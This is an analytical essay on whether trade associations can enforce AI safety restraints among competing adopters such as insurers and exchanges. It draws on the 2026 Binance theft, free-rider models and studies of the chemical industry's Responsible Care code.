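# Can Trade Associations Coordinate Safety Restraint Among Competing Companies That Adopt AI?

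## What would it mean for a trade association to limit how its members use AI?

A trade association is a non-profit body that companies in one line of business fund and run together. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, a study of American environmental codes, reports that these associations typically have voluntary membership, collect dues, seat executives from member companies on the board, and work mostly on lobbying, legal action, training and group discounts. Some also write a code, which is a set of rules or practices they ask or require members to follow. Codes have been a minor part of their work. Of the thousands of national associations in the United States, Nash counted only about seven with a code on environmental management.

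Hospitals, banks, insurers and film studios now use AI while competing with others in their industry. Through their trade associations, they could agree on a safety restraint, which means giving up a profitable use of AI or accepting a costly safeguard to reduce the risk of harm. Such an agreement would cover how companies use AI, not how AI labs build it. A large theft in the autumn of 2026 shows why the difference matters.

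### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, an exchange where customers trade and store cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew what his job was and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer with a job offer from a company that did not exist, and after several interviews sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days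 later they ran a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes before moving on to others.

It seems too strong to blame the hack on "vibe coding" (having an AI model write software from plain-language requests), as the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, does. The June engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool, but a malicious advertisement for a common installation program infected the computer. An engineer looking for a quite different tool could have clicked on it too.

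Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the hijacking of the victim's own AI was the only new thing about the attack. The rest was a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model".

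Binance's later statements give the AI tools a larger part in the theft than Segal does. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive He Yi said on 28 November that the exchange had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now tighten them. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports He as saying that overly broad access rights, granted while the company introduced its internal AI tools, may have contributed to the theft. It adds that investigators have not settled the final technical cause. The tools' share of the blame is therefore uncertain, but the weak point was fairly clearly a decision about access that Binance made itself.

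### What only the adopter decides

A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that builds AI models or systems. An adopter is an organisation that uses AI in its own business; European Union law calls it a deployer. Some companies are both. Binance counts as an adopter here because its business is running an exchange.

Developers have some say over how customers use their models. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, and they can write terms of use. But they do not run the hospital or the bank, and several decisions fall to the adopter alone:

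- Which tasks the AI gets. A hospital might let a model draft discharge letters and keep it away from drug doses.
- What permissions an agent has. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, so somebody has to choose which files it can open, which accounts it can log into and whether it can move money.
- When a person must approve. An insurer might let a system pay small claims unaided but send every refusal to a human.
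- When to switch the system off. A bank needs someone with the authority to stop a fraud filter that has begun blocking honest customers, and a way to carry on without it.

An association that limits its members' use of AI would write common answers to questions like these. The wording of those answers matters. Nash points out that environmental codes rarely set performance standards. The chemical industry's code on distribution, for example, told companies to take measures "appropriate to the risk level" and left each company to judge what was appropriate. A rule that members must keep "appropriate human oversight" of AI would leave them the same discretion. A rule that no AI tool may hold credentials for the system that signs withdrawals would be much harder to satisfy only on paper.

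Companies can adopt some sensible safeguards without an association, though. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that running untrusted code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, costs nothing and would have prevented the whole attack. Segal also suggested that companies promise in advance not to punish an employee who was job-hunting, ran something dangerous and reports it. These measures are cheap and mostly protect the company taking them, so an association can help just by telling its members about them. Because Binance had pledged to cover its customers' losses, it had a strong reason to tighten its permissions after the theft, with or without an association's code of conduct.

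The harder case is a safeguard that costs one company money while much of the benefit goes to others. Some of the harm from a company's failure falls on the rest of its sector. Binance apologised for the disruption to "the wider industry", and Nash found that in industries such as chemicals, where the public does not distinguish between producers, one company's accident damages the reputation of all. This gives companies a reason to free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without practising it themselves.

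### Who could set the limit

People often use "industry body" loosely, for organisations with very different powers. Five kinds matter here.

| Kind of body | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Serves the common interests of companies in one industry, and sometimes writes a code for them | American Chemistry Council |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Makes rules for its members and punishes breaches, with legal power and under a government regulator | FINRA, for American stockbrokers |
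| Professional licensing body | Decides which individuals may practise a profession | State Bar of California, for lawyers |
| Accreditor | Inspects organisations against a set of requirements and vouches for those that pass | The Joint Commission, for American hospitals |
| Standards body | Publishes specifications that others may choose to adopt | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |

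The trade association is in some ways the weakest of the five. A licensing body can end a career, but a trade association depends on its members for income. Nash observes that a company that dislikes the pressure can quit and still enjoy much of what the association's lobbying wins for the industry.

Standards bodies have a different limitation, which is that they cannot make companies follow the standards they publish. ISO has a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, but leaves it to others to certify companies against it. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards, concedes that voluntary standards are not a sufficient replacement for well-enforced law. It also asks standards bodies to guard against undue influence by vested interests and to stop any single interest from dominating. A trade association could hardly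 meet that test, because its board consists of the companies that the rules would restrain. It might still be able to restrain them, since their executives know where the risks are and members may accept rules from colleagues that they would fight if outsiders proposed them. But a strict code would need the consent of the people whose businesses it would restrict.

### What could hold a member to it

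Here, a limit is binding if members who break it face a penalty they cannot easily escape. That penalty can come from membership rules, a contract, a licence or the law.

Membership is the only one of these that an association controls by itself. An association of cryptocurrency exchanges could expel any exchange that lets an AI tool hold credentials for its withdrawal system. How much expulsion would hurt depends on what a member loses by leaving. The American Chemistry Council made its environmental code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership in 1989. According to Nash, some companies reportedly resigned when the association later pressed them to do more, and the association said it had never expelled anyone. The American textile makers' association did not require members to adopt its code, and about a third took part.

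A contract reaches further than an association's rules, because a company can leave an association and still need its customers, suppliers and insurers. Chemical distributors in the United States adopted a code that directed members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it, and Nash saw a wider move towards imposing codes on business partners. Companies that insure banks against cybercrime could likewise state in every policy that they will not pay for a loss if an AI agent moved the money without a person's approval. A bank that ignored the term would have to bear such a loss itself. The term would bind only banks that need the policy, and the insurers would have to avoid undercutting one another with looser terms.

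Where people need a licence to work, the penalty for breaking a rule on AI use can be losing that licence. A state bar could suspend a lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief without checking that the cases it cites exist. This is a severe sanction, but it falls on the individual lawyer, and the firm that bought the software and set the deadlines may escape it. Where companies themselves need a licence, as banks do, the regulator can attach conditions to the company's licence.

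A law applies to all companies in an industry, including those outside the trade association. For example, a legislature could ban health insurers from refusing to cover treatment based solely on an AI system's output, and fine those that do. The association's role would be to draft the rule, lobby for it, or help members comply.

These sources of force can be combined, and a trade association that wants more power than expulsion gives it will usually have to get that power from outside. The most complete example is a self-regulatory organisation. Where the law forbids a company to trade without belonging to one, expulsion closes the business.

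### How the AI labs' own pledges differ

The best-known AI promises of 2026 came from developers. In late September the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump, and their companies signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan in which the companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, give the staff who oversee these controls enough power, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board-level committee review the results.

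LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the White House's AI task force added deadlines in December. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027.

The Joint Commitment lists more demanding tasks than many industry codes do. Nash ranks codes by how reliably they lead to action, from declarations of commitment at the bottom, through policies and targets, to audits and published results at the top. The Joint Commitment includes an audit by a third party, someone outside both the company and its industry body, so on paper it ranks high on that scale.

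Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the agreement, and Trump called it "morally binding". LaCasse calls the new deadlines binding too, but reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Companies have no membership to lose, and no licence or statute backs the promise. The White House may well have informal ways of pressing a company to comply. A regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose rules if the industry does not act, might also encourage compliance, although Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject.

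The larger difference is that none of the pledge's four points concerns the access a customer gives to an AI tool running inside its business. All six companies could meet every deadline, and an exchange could still loosen its permissions in a hurry to adopt AI. Adopters' associations would have to address that gap, and they would have to do so with far more than six companies. The American Chemistry Council, for example, had 191 members in 2000.

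### What would count as success

A code succeeds if members behave differently than they would have without it. This is a stricter test than counting the members who sign, or even those who comply. Suppose the cryptocurrency exchanges adopted a code on AI permissions next month and Binance passed the first inspection. Little of that result would be due to the code, because Binance had already announced tighter permissions and had $6.3 billion at stake.

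Comparing an association's members with similar companies outside it gives a better estimate of its code's effect. Suppose 60% of an association's hospitals require a clinician to approve every AI-drafted prescription when the code is introduced, and 80% do two years later. If the share among similar hospitals outside the association rose from 60% to 75% over the same period, perhaps because their insurers insisted on it, the code probably accounts for only about five points of the members' 20-point increase.

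Comparing members with non-members only works if the two groups are otherwise similar, and they may not be. Poor performers have a reason to join a code in order to look like good ones, which economists call adverse selection. A simple comparison would then make the code look less effective than it is. Members also tend to slacken once they have joined, because their effort is hard to see. This is called moral hazard, and it actually makes the code less effective.

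Disasters are too rare for an association to judge its limits by measuring harm directly. A sector might go many years without a second theft on the scale of Binance's, whether or not its code of conduct was any good. Permissions, approvals and shutdowns happen every day and leave records, so an association could start checking whether its limits were working by having someone independent read those records.

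## Why would a company break a limit that protects its whole sector?

Suppose ten health insurers of equal size share a market, and their trade association asks each to have a person review every claim decision its AI makes. The review costs an insurer $4m a year. An insurer that drops it saves the $4m, but its AI then wrongly refuses some claims, and the resulting lawsuits, lost business and new regulation cost the sector $10m. The ten insurers share this cost equally, at $1m each.

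The example is invented, but its rule resembles a real one. In June 2025, dozens of American health insurers signed a pledge on prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before paying for a treatment. They promised, among other things, that a clinician would review every refusal made on clinical grounds. AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation by two insurers' associations to state regulators, lists this promise under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals".

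In the example, an insurer that drops the review while the others keep it saves $4m, bears $1m of the harm and ends the year $3m better off. The other nine lose $1m each. If all ten drop it, each saves $4m but bears $10m of harm, leaving it $6m worse off than if they had all kept it.

| Insurers that drop the review | Result for one that keeps it | Result for one that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | – |
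| 1 | -$1m | +$3m |
| 3 | -$3m | +$1m |
| 5 | -$5m | -$1m |
| 9 | -$9m | -$5m |
| 10 | – | -$6m |

Dropping the review adds $3m to an insurer's result whatever its rivals do. Its result rises from zero to $3m if all nine rivals keep their reviews, and from -$9m to -$6m if they have all dropped them. If all ten insurers follow this reasoning, each will end at -$6m, though each would have preferred zero.

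The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will not act on a common interest unless somebody compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for contributing. Many of his contemporaries assumed they would. Olson thought the problem remained even when members agreed completely on the goal and how to reach it. He modeled such groups on a competitive market, where all producers want a high price but each gains by selling more, which pushes the price down.

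An insurer might keep to the limit because it expects that if it broke the limit, its rivals would too, and everyone would lose. Olson considered this objection and thought it failed in large groups, because nobody notices when one member breaks the limit, so nobody changes plans in response.

### Why one insurer's mistake costs the others

The example makes the extreme assumption that an insurer's failure hurts its rivals as much as itself, but spillovers of this kind do exist. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King looked at 92 accidents at American chemical companies between 1980 and 2000 and measured how share prices across the industry moved over the following five days. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. After Bhopal it cost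 them about 1.1%, until the industry adopted its Responsible Care code and the loss became negligible. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4%, averaged over the whole period. So between Bhopal and the adoption of the code, an accident may have hurt other companies nearly as much as the company that had it.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls this shared reputation a "reputation commons", by analogy with a common pasture that any farmer can overgraze. Insurers may share one too, because a patient who receives a refusal letter cannot tell whether a doctor read the file or a model wrote the letter unaided. A careful insurer could publish its own error rate, but Lenox points out that such figures mean little without competitors' figures, and that a company which releases them may attract more scrutiny. Regulation can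 also spread the harm from one insurer's carelessness, since new rules on AI in claims review, a subject KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) surveys, could bind careful and careless insurers alike.

The incentive to break the limit also depends on how the damage adds up. In the example, each insurer that drops the review does another $10m of harm. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that the worst performer sets the level for everyone. If that were true of the insurers, the sector might lose $100m as soon as one of them dropped the review, and nothing more when others followed. The first to drop it would save $4m but bear $10m of the loss, so it would rather keep the review. Once any insurer had dropped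 it, however, the other nine could each save $4m by doing the same, so restraint would hold only as long as every insurer trusted all the others.

That trust could fail without anyone being greedy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, warns AI developers of the "unilateralist's curse". The more well-meaning actors decide independently whether something is safe, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly decide it is and go ahead. The same applies to companies that adopt AI. If each of the ten insurers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI no longer needs checking, and they err independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will make that mistake.

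A shared reputation can strengthen the incentive to be careful. In *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, Neeman, Ory and Yu (2016) model companies that sell under a common brand. They find that these companies sometimes invest more in quality than they would alone, for instance when quality control is the main concern and the brand starts with a poor reputation. Health insurers may well start with a poor reputation, but they do not sell under one brand, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

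### How large a penalty would have to be

An association can try to make breaches unprofitable by penalizing members that drop the review. A breach gains an insurer $3m, so an insurer that cares only about money will comply if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds $3m. If the association catches one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed $30m.

A trade association could hardly collect a $30m fine. Lenox notes that fines may raise competition-law concerns, and members can always quit. Suppose that leaving, by expulsion or by choice, costs an insurer $5m in lost training, discounts and standing with hospitals. An insurer facing a $30m fine would resign and lose the $5m. With the penalty limited to $5m, the chance of detection has to exceed 60% to deter a breach.

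If Olson's separate reward, the benefits available only through membership, were worth $12m to each insurer, a detection rate just above 25% would be enough to deter it from breaking the limit.

Even 25% may be optimistic for AI. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an index in which three in five health insurers had employees using "shadow AI", tools that staff use without their employer's approval. A trade association will struggle to detect AI use that insurers cannot see in their own offices.

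The gain from breaking the limit could also be larger than $3m. An insurer that drops the review can spend part of the saving on lower premiums and win customers from its rivals. If those customers bring in another $2m of profit, the expected penalty has to exceed $5m to deter the insurer. Expulsion would then not be enough, even if detection were certain.

### How many companies there are, and how many join

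The problem would be easier to solve in a more concentrated market. If two insurers shared the market and the other figures stayed the same, an insurer that dropped the review would save $4m but bear $5m of the harm, a net loss of $1m, so no one would need to enforce the limit. With three insurers, each would bear about $3.3m, and dropping the review would be profitable again. An insurer will keep the review voluntarily only if it bears more than 40% of the harm it does to the sector.

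Olson expected something similar in groups with one dominant member. An insurer that bore half of the harm would keep the review even if all its smaller rivals dropped theirs, and those rivals would benefit for free. He called this a tendency towards "exploitation" of the great by the small. It might explain why large, famous companies often lead on industry codes. But the 2026 list of signatories to the prior authorization pledge has about sixty entries, and $10m split equally among sixty companies is less than $170,000 each.

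Not every company will join. Suppose seven insurers sign the code and obey it, while three stay outside and drop the review. The three cause $30m of harm, which is shared equally among all ten insurers at $3m each. Each member loses $3m, while each outsider still gains $1m overall because it saved $4m by dropping the review.

The members have reason to be annoyed, but they still do better than they would with no code, when everyone would end at -$6m. With four members and six outsiders, each member also ends at -$6m, so the code brings it no benefit. With five members, each ends at -$5m, so the code leaves its members better off once five have joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains more generally that part of a group can gain by cooperating even if the rest contribute nothing, and that those who cooperate cannot punish the rest by giving up without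 hurting themselves.

But each member would gain $3m by leaving. If one of the seven left and dropped the review, there would be four outsiders, and the company that left would move from -$3m to zero. Lenox cites a model by Segerson and Dawson in which the fear that a programme will collapse keeps some companies in it. This can happen here only when the code has exactly five members. If one of the five leaves, the other four gain nothing by carrying on, so they may well give up. The company that left would then end at -$6m instead of -$5m. If one of seven leaves, the remaining six would lose $4m each by carrying on and $6m each by giving up, so nobody would believe a threat to give up. Taken literally, the sums imply that half the sector would join the code and the other half would exploit it.

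Outsiders do more damage if they compete on price. Olson distinguished benefits that outsiders can enjoy without taking anything from members, such as a successful lobbying campaign, from benefits such as a higher price, where an outsider's extra sales reduce the members' sales. He thought that agreements to secure a higher price almost always needed every company to take part. A costly safety code seems to share features of both. Outsiders can benefit from the sector's good name without using it up, but they can also use their $4m to undercut the members.

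### Whether it helps that companies meet every year

Insurers face the same rivals year after year, so they can punish cheats without an association. They could agree that if one insurer drops the review, the rest will drop theirs for the following year. The cheat would gain $3m in the first year and, if the others noticed, lose $6m in the second. Ignoring interest, the threat deters cheating only if they notice more than half of all breaches. If they notice one in ten, the retaliation must last more than five years.

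For the threat of retaliation to work, a potential cheat also has to believe that the others would carry it out. Tolerating one cheat costs the nine honest insurers $1m each, while retaliating costs them $6m each, so they would be tempted to complain but not retaliate. Retaliation would also harm the patients of nine insurers that had kept their word, and a false alarm could trigger it.

Punishment works better when it falls only on the cheater. Lenox gives the example of lobster fishermen in New England who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Companies cannot lawfully destroy a rival's property, and competition law limits their power to boycott a rival.

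### Who joins, and what they do afterwards

Real insurers differ in how careful they already are, and this affects who signs a code. Suppose joining costs $2m in dues and paperwork, and nobody checks whether members keep their promises. Membership might be worth $1m to an insurer with few complaints, but $3m to one facing a string of lawsuits over wrongful refusals, which could tell a court that it followed accepted practice. Only the second would join, an example of adverse selection. Lenox describes the same legal benefit, noting that a company that adopts its industry's standard practices has evidence that it was not wilfully negligent, even if its results are poor.

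Barnett and King give four conditions for membership to identify the better companies. Joining must be too demanding for poor performers, good performers must want to join, someone credible (usually a third-party auditor) must check, and customers or others must be able to reward or punish individual companies. The insurers' promise of clinical review fails at least the first condition. BCBSA's *2026 will bring progress on simplifying prior authorization* calls it "a standard already in place", so signing committed an insurer to nothing new. So much of the sector signed, including UnitedHealthcare, Elevance, Cigna, Humana and many small plans, that there was little selection of either better or worse insurers. A patient therefore cannot use the list to find an insurer that reviews refusals properly.

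Moral hazard starts after a company has joined. Suppose the $4m pays for clinicians who spend ten minutes on each AI decision. An insurer could cut that to one minute and save $3.6m. Every file would still carry a clinician's signature, so an inspector who checked only for signatures would find full compliance. If a one-minute review catches almost no errors, the insurer has gained $2.6m while technically following the code, with much less risk of detection than if it had dismissed the clinicians.

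The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* raises a similar worry about another part of the pledge, answering 80% of approvals in real time by 2027. The organization, a critic of the pledge, thinks that attempts to speed up decisions often depend on overworked clinicians or on algorithms that cut corners.

An industry code can make it harder to spot a company that breaks the limit. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how an industry standard can act as a "smoke screen". Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences, but a code makes the companies look alike. For example, an insurer that once had to explain how it checks its AI could just say that it follows the association's rules.

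### The harm that the insurers do not count

The $10m in the example is what unreviewed decisions cost the insurers. The harm to a patient who goes without treatment after a wrongful refusal is counted only if the patient sues, complains or changes insurer.

Even a code that every member obeyed could be too weak. Suppose the insurers considered a stricter rule that a specialist in the relevant field must review each refusal. Each insurer that adopted the rule would pay $3m, and its doing so would spare the sector as a whole $2m and patients $8m. If all ten adopted it, each would pay $3m and get back $2m, so even a well-run association with no cheats would vote it down. Yet each $3m spent would have prevented $10m of harm. Olson noted that what is good for a group need not be good for society, and gave the example of a tariff, which helps an industry at its customers' expense. Solving the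 free-rider problem would get the insurers the code that suits them best, which may be weaker than the one their patients need.

### Whether codes can work without penalties

Olson's argument, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes became known as the "zero contribution thesis", is too pessimistic as a general law. Barnett and King recount that her case studies showed people managing fisheries, forests and water supplies through rules they had made themselves, where they could negotiate the rules, watch one another and enforce them. Businesses sometimes do this too. Competing hotel owners at Niagara Falls agreed to limit development that would have spoiled the view. But enforcement was part of Ostrom's account, and a clinician who has stopped reading files is much harder to notice than a new building beside a waterfall.

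Other scholars go further and think a code can change behaviour without formal penalties. King and Lenox distinguish three ways this could happen. The first is shame. In a closed meeting, an association could show its members' chief executives how many of each named insurer's AI refusals patients had overturned on appeal. The second is a change in values, so that claims managers come to regard an unreviewed refusal as malpractice and would not consider sending one. The third is shared know-how. An insurer that discovers its AI mishandles a certain kind of claim could tell the others how to find the fault.

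Sharing know-how could make a penalty unnecessary. If members taught one another to do the same review for $0.8m, an insurer would save less by dropping it than the $1m of harm it bears itself, so it would keep the review out of self-interest. But this works only for safeguards that can become very cheap. Shame might deter a breach on its own if executives dread it enough, but somebody would still have to discover the breach. Only a change in values would make companies behave well when nobody was watching.

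King and Lenox turned the disagreement into testable predictions. If informal pressure works, members should improve faster than comparable companies outside the code, and the worst performers should improve most, since they face the most pressure and have the most to learn. If members mainly want cover, they should improve more slowly than outsiders. Outsiders might also copy the members' good practices, and comparing the two groups could then miss the code's effect. In that case, King and Lenox predicted, the whole industry would improve faster once the code existed. Industry-wide improvement is weaker evidence, because a new law or a cheaper technology could also cause it.

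A change in the code's rules would provide a clearer test. If an association ran a code on goodwill for some years and then introduced inspections and expulsion, a sudden improvement at that point among members but not outsiders would suggest that goodwill had not been enough. Comparing cheap safeguards with expensive ones would also help. If members keep logs of their AI's decisions but skimp on clinicians' time, they have probably learned from one another without accepting much restraint.

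The evidence from insurers' prior authorization pledge is mixed so far. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) report in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that, by AHIP's count, insurers have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, or 11%, since the announcement, even though they face no formal penalty for breaking the pledge. But the article also reports that some insurers now say they will not carry out all of the promises. Sabrina Corlette, a health insurance researcher at Georgetown University, told the reporters that insurers without clear rules will do what makes financial sense.

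The 11% figure is compatible with her view. AHIP and BCBSA told regulators that the cuts concentrated on services with clear guidelines and strong patterns of use, which are presumably the requests that insurers lose least by approving without review. The figure also measures only how often insurers require approval, so it doesn't show how they use AI. To assess the promise of clinical review, it would be more useful to know how many minutes a clinician spends on each refusal, and whether that time falls when nobody is going to check.

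## Have trade-association codes changed what members do?

The insurers' pledge dates only from 2025, so it has had little time to change anything. American chemical companies have had a code from their trade association, Responsible Care, since 1989. Researchers can check what these companies did because the Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from individual factories since 1987, whether or not the owner belongs to an association.

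Members seem to have polluted as much as similar companies outside the code, and possibly more, but they probably had fewer accidents. The association later required outside audits, but two studies detected no benefit from them.

### What Responsible Care asked for

The code was a response to public distrust. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Bhopal leak caused much of the decline, although it involved only one company, Union Carbide. In October 1989 the association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, process safety, employee health, distribution, and what suppliers and customers did with the chemicals.

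Like the distribution code described earlier, the pollution code left much to each company's judgement. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Under Responsible Care, each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment before sending it to the association. No outsider had to check it. By 2000 the association had never used its power to expel members, and it had only recently begun to contact members that were making slow progress and offer them help. One of its board members described this as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Responsible Care's first decade therefore came close to testing whether a code can work through goodwill and peer pressure alone.

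### Members did not clean up faster

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and product line would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

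Companies that were dirtier than others of their size and line of business were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. Large companies and those with familiar names were also more likely to join. From 1990 on, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members.

The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, a method known as fixed effects. This method controls for lasting traits of a company, such as an old factory. But it can estimate the code's effect only from companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of these, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The study therefore provides no evidence that the code helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

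The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990. Non-members accounted for the faster decline, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention onto the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates how much the code reduced pollution nationally, though the extra reduction would have come from companies that had not signed it.

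### Separating the code from the companies that join it

Companies choose whether to join a code, and this can distort estimates of its effect, a problem researchers call self-selection. A code that attracts poor performers will look less effective than it is, but if companies that were already planning to cut pollution joined for the publicity, the code would get credit for cuts they would have made anyway.

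One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that pushes companies to join but has no other effect on the outcome researchers want to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership covers the whole company, so a Dow plant in Louisiana also comes under the code, even though nobody there put any pressure on it. Researchers can then compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had no such push to join.

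Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this approach to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They also used a second set of instruments, including whether a company had belonged to the association before the code existed. They estimate that Responsible Care raised the toxicity-weighted pollution of members' plants by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset nearly four years of decline.

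It's hard to know how reliable the 15.9% estimate is. The working paper, which used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that pressure on one plant does not affect pollution at another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, the estimate would understate the code's harm. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimate would include pollution that the code did not cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical tests of their instruments offer some reassurance. Still, the safest reading is that the code did not reduce members' pollution and may have increased it by an uncertain amount.

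### Members probably had fewer accidents

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%, which implies that about 4.3 would have happened otherwise.

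Their instrument this time was pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join. They assume this pressure did not itself affect accidents, which seems less safe than the assumption in the Dow example. A plant that seals its pipes to satisfy a pollution regulator may well leak and explode less often, and the analysis would then attribute to the code a reduction in accidents that the regulator caused.

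Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used matching, which compares members' plants with outsiders' plants that have similar recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, about 15% of the same baseline. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, so the estimate is too low if members' plants were riskier than the data show.

The larger estimate is also hard to reconcile with the smaller one. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report a fall of 5.75 per 100 plants in process-safety accidents and accidents involving breaches of the code. These are a subset of all accidents, so they cannot have fallen by more than the total unless other accidents increased. The two figures presumably come from different models or samples, but the discrepancy is a reason to rely on the smaller estimate. Even that estimate matters in practice, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran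 calculate that it implies savings of $180 million a year.

Responsible Care also seems to have reduced the damage that one company's accident did to other companies' share prices, as the previous section described. Barnett and King traced the change to accidents at member companies, which hurt the rest of the industry less than before. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so non-members benefited without joining. Barnett and King also tested whether the fading memory of Bhopal explained the change and found that it did not.

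Their preferred explanation is that members had become better at reassuring people. Under the code, companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant came away less afraid of it. Some of this reassurance may have been justified, if plants were becoming safer. But share prices can recover without any change in the plants, and if a company's accidents no longer embarrass its rivals, they will put less pressure on it to prevent another.

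### Compulsory audits made no measurable difference

After the early criticism, the industry replaced the programme's leaders, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members that fell short. Andrew King, who had co-written the critical study of 2000, described these reforms in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and thought they were working. He cited his later research, which found participants more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste.

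Third-party certification became compulsory in 2005. Researchers can therefore apply the test proposed in the previous section by checking whether members suddenly improved when inspections began.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) looked for such an improvement in the emissions of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It used instrumental variables to account for self-selection and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies. It compared the change among members after 2005 with the change among non-members and found no significant difference.

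The accident study could easily have missed a modest benefit, though. It has 10,315 observations, each covering one plant for one year. If a third came from members and 40% of those fell in 2005 or later, that leaves about 1,400. At 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, members would have had about 60 accidents in those years. A benefit the size of the smaller estimate above would have prevented nine of them, but a count of 60 typically varies by seven or eight by chance. So the study is better evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

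Emissions are easier to measure, because every plant reports some every year, so the null result on pollution is more puzzling. Some members may have prepared for their audits before 2005, which would hide part of the effect. The auditors may have been lenient, or they may have checked carefully for the wrong thing. If a code requires a waste-reduction programme, an auditor can confirm that the programme exists, has a manager and has its paperwork in order, even if the plant produces as much waste as before.

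### Who pays for the harm

One possible reason a code would reduce accidents but not pollution is that companies bear much of the cost of their own accidents and little of the cost of their pollution. None of these studies tested this interpretation directly.

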